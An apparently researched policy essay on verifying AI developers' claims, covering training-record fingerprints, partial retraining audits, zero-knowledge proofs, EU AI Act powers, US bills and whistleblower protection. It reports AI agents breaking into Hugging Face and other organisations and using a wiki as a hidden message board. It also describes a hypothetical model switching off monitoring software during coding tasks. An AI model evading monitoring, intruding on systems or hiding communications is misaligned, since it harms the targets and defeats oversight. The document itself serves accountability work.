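On the day training ends, the developer sends a regulator the fingerprint of its training record, 625, and keeps the record itself private. A year later, investigators ask about hacking. If the developer deletes the hacking manuals from the record, the fingerprint changes to 230, and the regulator can see that the record has been altered.

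In the last row, the developer hides the deletion by inflating the chat logs to 695, which gives 625 again, so the toy version is unsafe for real use. Real hash functions make this impractical. A common type has about $10^{77}$ possible codes, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second record with the same code.

Developers can also arrange fingerprints in a tree, so that one short code covers millions of files. A developer can later reveal a single file and prove that it was among them without showing the others. If OpenAI had deposited fingerprints of its two pirated book datasets before deleting them, the authors suing it could now check whether the recovered versions are complete.

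An auditor can't use the fingerprint to detect manuals that the developer left out before calculating it, so the auditor also needs a way to connect the training record to the weights.

### Rerunning part of the training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two requirements for verifying a training record. The training it describes must produce the claimed results, and faking an equally convincing record without doing that training must be infeasible.

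In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer hand over its training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). Checking these by repeating the entire training run would be far too expensive, because a government that did so routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

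An auditor can check a developer's training records by rerunning a few segments of the training. For each segment, they load the checkpoint from the start, train on the data the developer listed, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Computer chips introduce small random differences, so the auditor allows a gap that is small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to control these differences so that an auditor can reproduce the training, but the method makes training slower and requires more storage.

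Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 segments and an auditor reruns 50 chosen at random, using about 5% of the original computation. If the developer falsified 100 segments, the auditor will almost certainly rerun at least one of them. With 10 falsified segments the chance is about 40%, and with one it is 5%.

A test that takes less computation can cover every segment. If the record lists a passage in segment 7, the model should predict that passage noticeably better at the next checkpoint, and the effect should then fade. Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. By sampling 1% of the data, they could run their new tests with about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The tests revealed when a developer had skipped data it claimed to use. They also revealed when it had spliced two training runs together, because the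 later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data.

A developer might also search for a harmless dataset that would lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing even one document then changes both, so the existing checkpoints no longer match.

The memory test can confirm that the model saw the listed data, but it can't find unlisted data because the auditor doesn't know which passages to try. Rerunning the training can reveal additions because extra data changes the resulting weights. In the GPT-2 experiments, rerunning detected the change when computer code made up just 5% of a single segment of ordinary web text. But a developer that adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments will probably escape detection, as will one that adds a few documents to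 plant a hidden behaviour.

An independent record of training could help auditors detect omissions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes logging snapshots of a model's weights during training. An inspector could then demand a training record that explains each snapshot. If the developer left a whole training run out of its records, it would have no record to explain the snapshots from that run.

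The biggest gap for today's AI agents is reinforcement learning. The model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't finalize the dataset in advance, and the safeguard based on the data's hash doesn't apply. METR's agreement with OpenAI concerns a run of this type.

### Checks that the developer cannot anticipate

A developer that knows which segments of a training run an auditor will repeat can do those properly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by drawing the segments at random only after the developer has submitted a fingerprint of its checkpoints. The developer submits one fingerprint at the end of each pass through the data, covering all the checkpoints from that pass.

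Researchers tested the scheme on 2,700 runs of small models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Invented runs that copied statistics from genuine training got past every statistical detector they tried, and only repeating the calculations exposed them. Forged logs had passed earlier schemes and cost less to produce than honest training, so auditors should expect attempts to beat this one.

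In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mainly because the verifier trained a reference model. No regulator could afford that for a leading AI model. Rerunning the sampled segments took under 1.5 seconds per run, so this part of the scheme looks more promising for large models. The scheme verifies only submitted runs, so a developer could still train other versions in private.

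An auditor who reruns a segment of training needs the developer's data and weights, and suitable hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. The auditor could then check secret material without taking it away, though someone would have to build the centre and both sides would have to agree on who runs it.

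### Proof without handing over the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs could, in principle, replace much of this trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data they used. A developer could register a fingerprint of its weights and later prove that those weights produced a given answer to a given question. It could then no longer pass off an answer from another model, or an answer to another question, as genuine.

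Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15 minutes. Proving a single step of retraining for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. A full training run has many thousands of steps, so nobody can yet prove a full run for a leading model. Special chips that isolate a calculation are much faster, but an auditor who uses them has to trust the chip manufacturer.

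*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation needed to prove training by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scored. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions. For the main operations in a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check.

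A regulator could use such a proof to verify a safety score without seeing the model. The proof wouldn't settle a dispute like the one between OpenAI and the newspapers, because it doesn't show which data or methods the developer used in training.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers of an audit how much the auditor accepted without verifying.

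| Level | What the auditor assumes about the developer's honesty | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges one system. | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | The auditor relies less on the company's statements, sees more private information and looks at risks across the whole company. | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
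| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted but can't completely rule out serious deception. | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor doesn't have to assume honesty, because they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. | Not yet feasible |

The levels help people avoid using an audit for the wrong purpose. A customer can use an AAL-1 audit to learn whether an honest company has overlooked a flaw. The audit is of little use to a prosecutor who suspects the company is hiding something, because the auditor has assumed much of what the prosecutor wants to find out. METR's investigation at OpenAI went much deeper than a black-box test, but it fell short of AAL-4 because it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

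Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days if the company changes its model, and they want findings to state the conditions under which they hold. An auditor could include a fingerprint of the weights to identify the exact version the finding covers.

The methods for AAL-4 are still far from ready. The main trial of the low-compute memory tests used a model with 124 million parameters. Proofs of test results have worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they don't cover training. A law can compel a developer to hand over its weights and training records, but the auditor would still have to establish that the weights were the right ones and that no records were missing.

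## Laws and bills that compel answers and access

In May 2017 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during a 2014 merger review. Under the AI Act, the Commission can now also fine AI developers for misleading it, and it can demand a model's weights to check an answer itself. Members of the US Congress have also proposed strong oversight powers, but none of their bills has become law.

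### Facebook's answer about WhatsApp

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion, the European Commission wanted to know whether it could combine the two services' user data. It asked whether Facebook could "establish reliable automated matching between Facebook users' accounts and WhatsApp users' accounts", according to Pfeifle, in *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros*. Facebook said it could not. It gave misleading information twice, first in its merger notification and then in its reply to a request for information, according to BetaNews' *Facebook hit with massive fine for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

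The Commission approved the merger. In August 2016 WhatsApp published new terms that let it link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Facebook €110 million for misleading or incorrect information* reports that the Commission found this matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this.

When Facebook launched the feature, it revealed that its earlier answer was wrong. An AI developer that falsely denies its model has some ability could likewise reveal this by selling that ability later. But a developer that hides a failed safety test has no reason to ever mention it publicly.

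The Commission could have fined Facebook up to 1% of its annual turnover, about twice the actual fine, but reduced the amount because the company cooperated. It left the merger in place because the approval had also rested on other grounds, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. Europe's main consumer organisation regretted that the merger was left in place. The fine was a record for this kind of offence but less than 1% of the price of WhatsApp. If the approval didn't depend on Facebook's answer, the company gained little by misleading the Commission, perhaps only a quicker review.

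### What the Commission can demand from AI developers

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four main articles on these powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
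| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep and "any additional information" needed to judge whether they comply (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if they leave something out.

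Article 101 of the EU AI Act covers incorrect, misleading and incomplete replies, so a selectively truthful answer can break the law. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to mislead, because negligence is enough. A developer can therefore be fined even if the lawyer who wrote the reply never saw the test logs, since somebody at the company should have shown them to him.

The maximum fine is the same for breaking the Act and for hiding the breach, which leaves a gap. Suppose a developer would pay a fine $F$ if it admitted a breach. If it hides the breach, the Commission finds out with probability $d$ and fines it twice, once for the breach and once for the misleading reply. On average, hiding costs

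$$2dF,$$

which is less than $F$ whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. The Commission could narrow the gap by charging less for breaches that developers admit promptly. With a discount of 75%, hiding would stop paying once the chance of discovery passed one in eight.

### Weights, and the question of training records

The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the answers it has received are insufficient, or to investigate a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*), but does not mention weights.

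The more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled that question this summer. It lists access to model weights, source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

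The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps the developer from reading the evaluators' questions. The developer might still substitute a more cautious model, but evaluators who hold the weights could detect this.

The regulation's list does not include training records. Employee-level access would probably cover many of them, since engineers work with training data and logs every day. But the regulation entitles the Commission to the necessary "elements of the general-purpose AI model", and a developer could argue that the data used to make a model is not an element of it. The Commission could more easily claim earlier saved versions of the model, because each one is itself a set of weights.

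Article 91 offers a safer route. The Commission can use it to request the documentation that developers must keep, which includes where the training data came from and how they selected it. It can also request logs as additional information if it needs them to judge compliance. No court has yet ruled on the scope of either article.

Some of the regulation's procedural rules would have helped in the Facebook case. If the Commission closes proceedings because of incomplete or misleading information, it can reopen them. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request or evaluation restarts that period, up to ten years in total. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a serious risk and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer broke the law.

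### Four months of enforcement

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described their contents to a news site, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

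Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every developer because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. That may be efficient, but it is a poor way to catch misleading answers. The fine for an incomplete reply applies to answers to formal requests, so a company that explains itself in an informal meeting probably faces less legal risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received formal requests in October, about the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and at three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices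 since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. California has also been trying to get OpenAI to disclose the number of incidents, so the two governments could compare its replies.

People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings may follow in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has threatened much stronger measures than it has used. In September another spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

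The Commission has also withheld information. OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and on 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Cornelißen notes that the spokesman refused to say when the report had arrived. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, so outsiders need that date to tell whether OpenAI was late.

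The hardest legal problem is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has at least one easier argument, because METR found that about 5% of the attackers ran on a public OpenAI model, and a model already on sale is hard to describe as a prototype. If the exemption covers the rest, the EU's powers are weakest over the internal models that outsiders know least about.

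### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | When it would apply | Who would examine the developer |
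|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, in the July version | Throughout a model's life | Independent auditors |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model | Before release | The government, which must approve the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Liability when a model harms third parties in ways its developer did not intend, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mostly 18 months after the law passes | Government evaluators working inside the company |

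The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with others on 23 July, according to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place. The revision still sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own plan, but not that the plan was good enough.

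Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would let a regulator refuse approval because it remained unconvinced, as California's regulator could with Volkswagen. The developer would lose money for every week of delay, which gives it a reason to answer fully. But a licence covers a release, so a model that a developer only uses internally might never come up for approval, and much of the trouble in 2026 came from such models.

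The SAFE AI draft comes closest to solving that problem, because an evaluator working inside the company could notice a test that nobody had mentioned. Its liability rule is less useful against concealment, because a developer that hides a test result owes nothing under it until a model harms someone.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, defined "critical safety incidents" without requiring actual harm, unlike state laws. An escape that hurt nobody could therefore have counted. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which California's SB 53 includes.

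All three proposals lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI, so Trahan and Schiff may have a better chance next year. President Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

### New York's law and the White House accord

States have moved faster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports for the most advanced models. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements,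 for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess developers. The law applies from January 2027.

A 72-hour deadline gives a developer less time to polish its account, but it may also produce reports full of mistakes that the developer has to correct later. New York should treat an early report as provisional. Its law has the same main gap as California's, because an incident generally doesn't have to be reported until it causes harm. A duty to report also doesn't give officials access to the developer's records. A state that doubts an answer still needs a subpoena, and California's subpoena to OpenAI ended in a lawsuit.

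The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has set the standards to check those controls against. A company that wanted an easy audit could use that month to agree on a narrow scope with its auditor.

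Under the accord, auditors who start in January can still record what they asked for and whether they got it, which no bill will achieve this winter. A later regulator could begin from those lists.

### Employees who report concealment

Regulators often learn that an answer is incomplete from someone who helped prepare it. Legal protection makes such people more likely to speak, which raises $d$, the chance of discovery, more cheaply than hiring inspectors does.

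SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. It may not help a data engineer who learns that a colleague deleted the logs. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to act. Outside evaluators are not included, so this protection would not fit a dispute over talking to METR well, like the one between Korbak and OpenAI. Legislators could fix that by also protecting reports to approved evaluators.

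Since August, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has opened a reporting tool for them, along with separate channels for complaints and for companies that build on other firms' models. The directive probably does little to protect an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer could dismiss them under American law. They can still send the AI Office a tip, but it would be safer to do so anonymously.

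The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. The Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections taken from a bipartisan bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Companies worry, with some reason, that such laws could excuse leaks of trade secrets. Lawmakers can address most of that concern by protecting disclosures to a regulator that must keep them confidential. Employees can also be wrong about what they saw, so officials should use a tip to decide which records to request, not as the sole basis for a penalty.

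### Objections to compelled access

The usual objection to compelled disclosure is that it would expose trade secrets, and the EU has the most developed rules for handling this. Its officials and outside experts must keep what they see confidential. In proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and describe every passage it wants hidden. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission keeps the full document, and the redactions apply only to other readers. California's training-data law provides no similar way to disclose information privately.

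Theft of the weights is a more serious risk, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards, and every copy in a government office gives spies another target. The regulation does not require the Commission to take a copy. Evaluators could work on the developer's machines, though the newspapers suing OpenAI ran into problems when they worked on equipment that OpenAI controlled. A reasonable compromise is to inspect the weights on the developer's premises, check them against a fingerprint filed earlier, and take away only the results. Officials can avoid the risk entirely by not asking for weights when a list of tests would answer the question.

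Privacy is a smaller obstacle for safety regulators than it was for the newspapers, because most safety tests contain no customers' conversations. When investigators do need real conversations, they can ask for a random sample with the names removed, as the court in New York did.

American constitutional law restricts officials' power to search a company more than their power to question it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let government evaluators open any file at an AI company might face the same challenge, unless courts put AI among the few industries so closely regulated that they must expect inspections. Requiring disclosure as a condition of a licence is easier to defend. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984),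 the court held that a pesticide maker that submitted secret data to register its products, knowing how the government could use the data, had no right to compensation for that use. xAI's free-speech argument against California is also weaker when a company must answer a regulator in confidence than when it must publish.

Under *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the European Commission can compel companies to supply facts and documents but not to admit that they broke the law. A request for every test run in March should be allowed, and is also better than asking "Did you conceal a dangerous result?", which might not be.

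These rules depend on regulators having enough staff to read and check the answers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On copyright alone, the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks for staff who can verify claims about computing power and test results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem in the United States. A rule that a model must pass an assessment before release is effective only to the extent that the assessing agency can keep up with releases.

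Outside experts could fill the gap, but there are few of them, and the best have worked with the companies. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so the people who know most about looking inside AI companies may have trouble qualifying. The regulation does not ban such ties outright, and I expect some flexibility because there are so few specialists.

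Government evaluators don't depend on a developer's goodwill. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the Commerce Department answers to the president, who may want to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Officials with full access to a model that is good at hacking may also want to use it. Written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal to the courts and a second evaluator from outside government would make such abuse harder to hide.

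### One withheld test under two systems

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer tests whether its new model will switch off monitoring software during a long coding task. The model does so in 12 of 200 runs. Engineers shorten the task, repeat the test and get no failures. The developer releases the model in April with a safety report that gives only the second result. In June one of the engineers uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report the first result.

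| Stage in the EU | What the Commission does | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Asks for every test involving monitoring since January, without mentioning the tip | List only the published test, because staff called the first one a "pilot" |
| Second request | Asks for pilots and their logs | Hand over the logs, or say that it kept none |
| Evaluation | Demands the March weights and runs the long task itself, with logging switched off | Give access, or say that it deleted that version |
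| Preliminary findings | Sets out why the first reply was incomplete | Answer in up to 50 pages, with at least 21 days to do so |
| Decision | Imposes a fine or closes the case | Challenge the fine in court |

The developer can already be fined for the first reply, because the request covered every test and the list left one out. If its annual turnover is $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. The evaluation would show whether the danger is real, provided the Commission runs the task enough times. A model that fails 6% of the time has a 29% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure, but almost no chance of completing 200.

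If each of the first four stages took only three weeks, the model would stay on sale for twelve weeks before a decision. The Commission could shorten that with an urgent order, but it would first need evidence of a breach and of serious danger, and at the start its only evidence is one engineer's account. If the developer had used the model only internally, it could also have argued that the research exemption covered the test.

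Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before April. If the engineer spoke up in March, the regulator could ask for the full list of tests and withhold approval until it was satisfied. The developer would then have a strong reason to find the pilot's logs quickly.

If the engineer waited until June, the regulator would have based its decision on the published result and any tests it ran itself. Those tests would have caught the problem only if the regulator had happened to choose a long enough coding task. The government could still block the model after the tip arrived, but by then customers would have been using it for two months.
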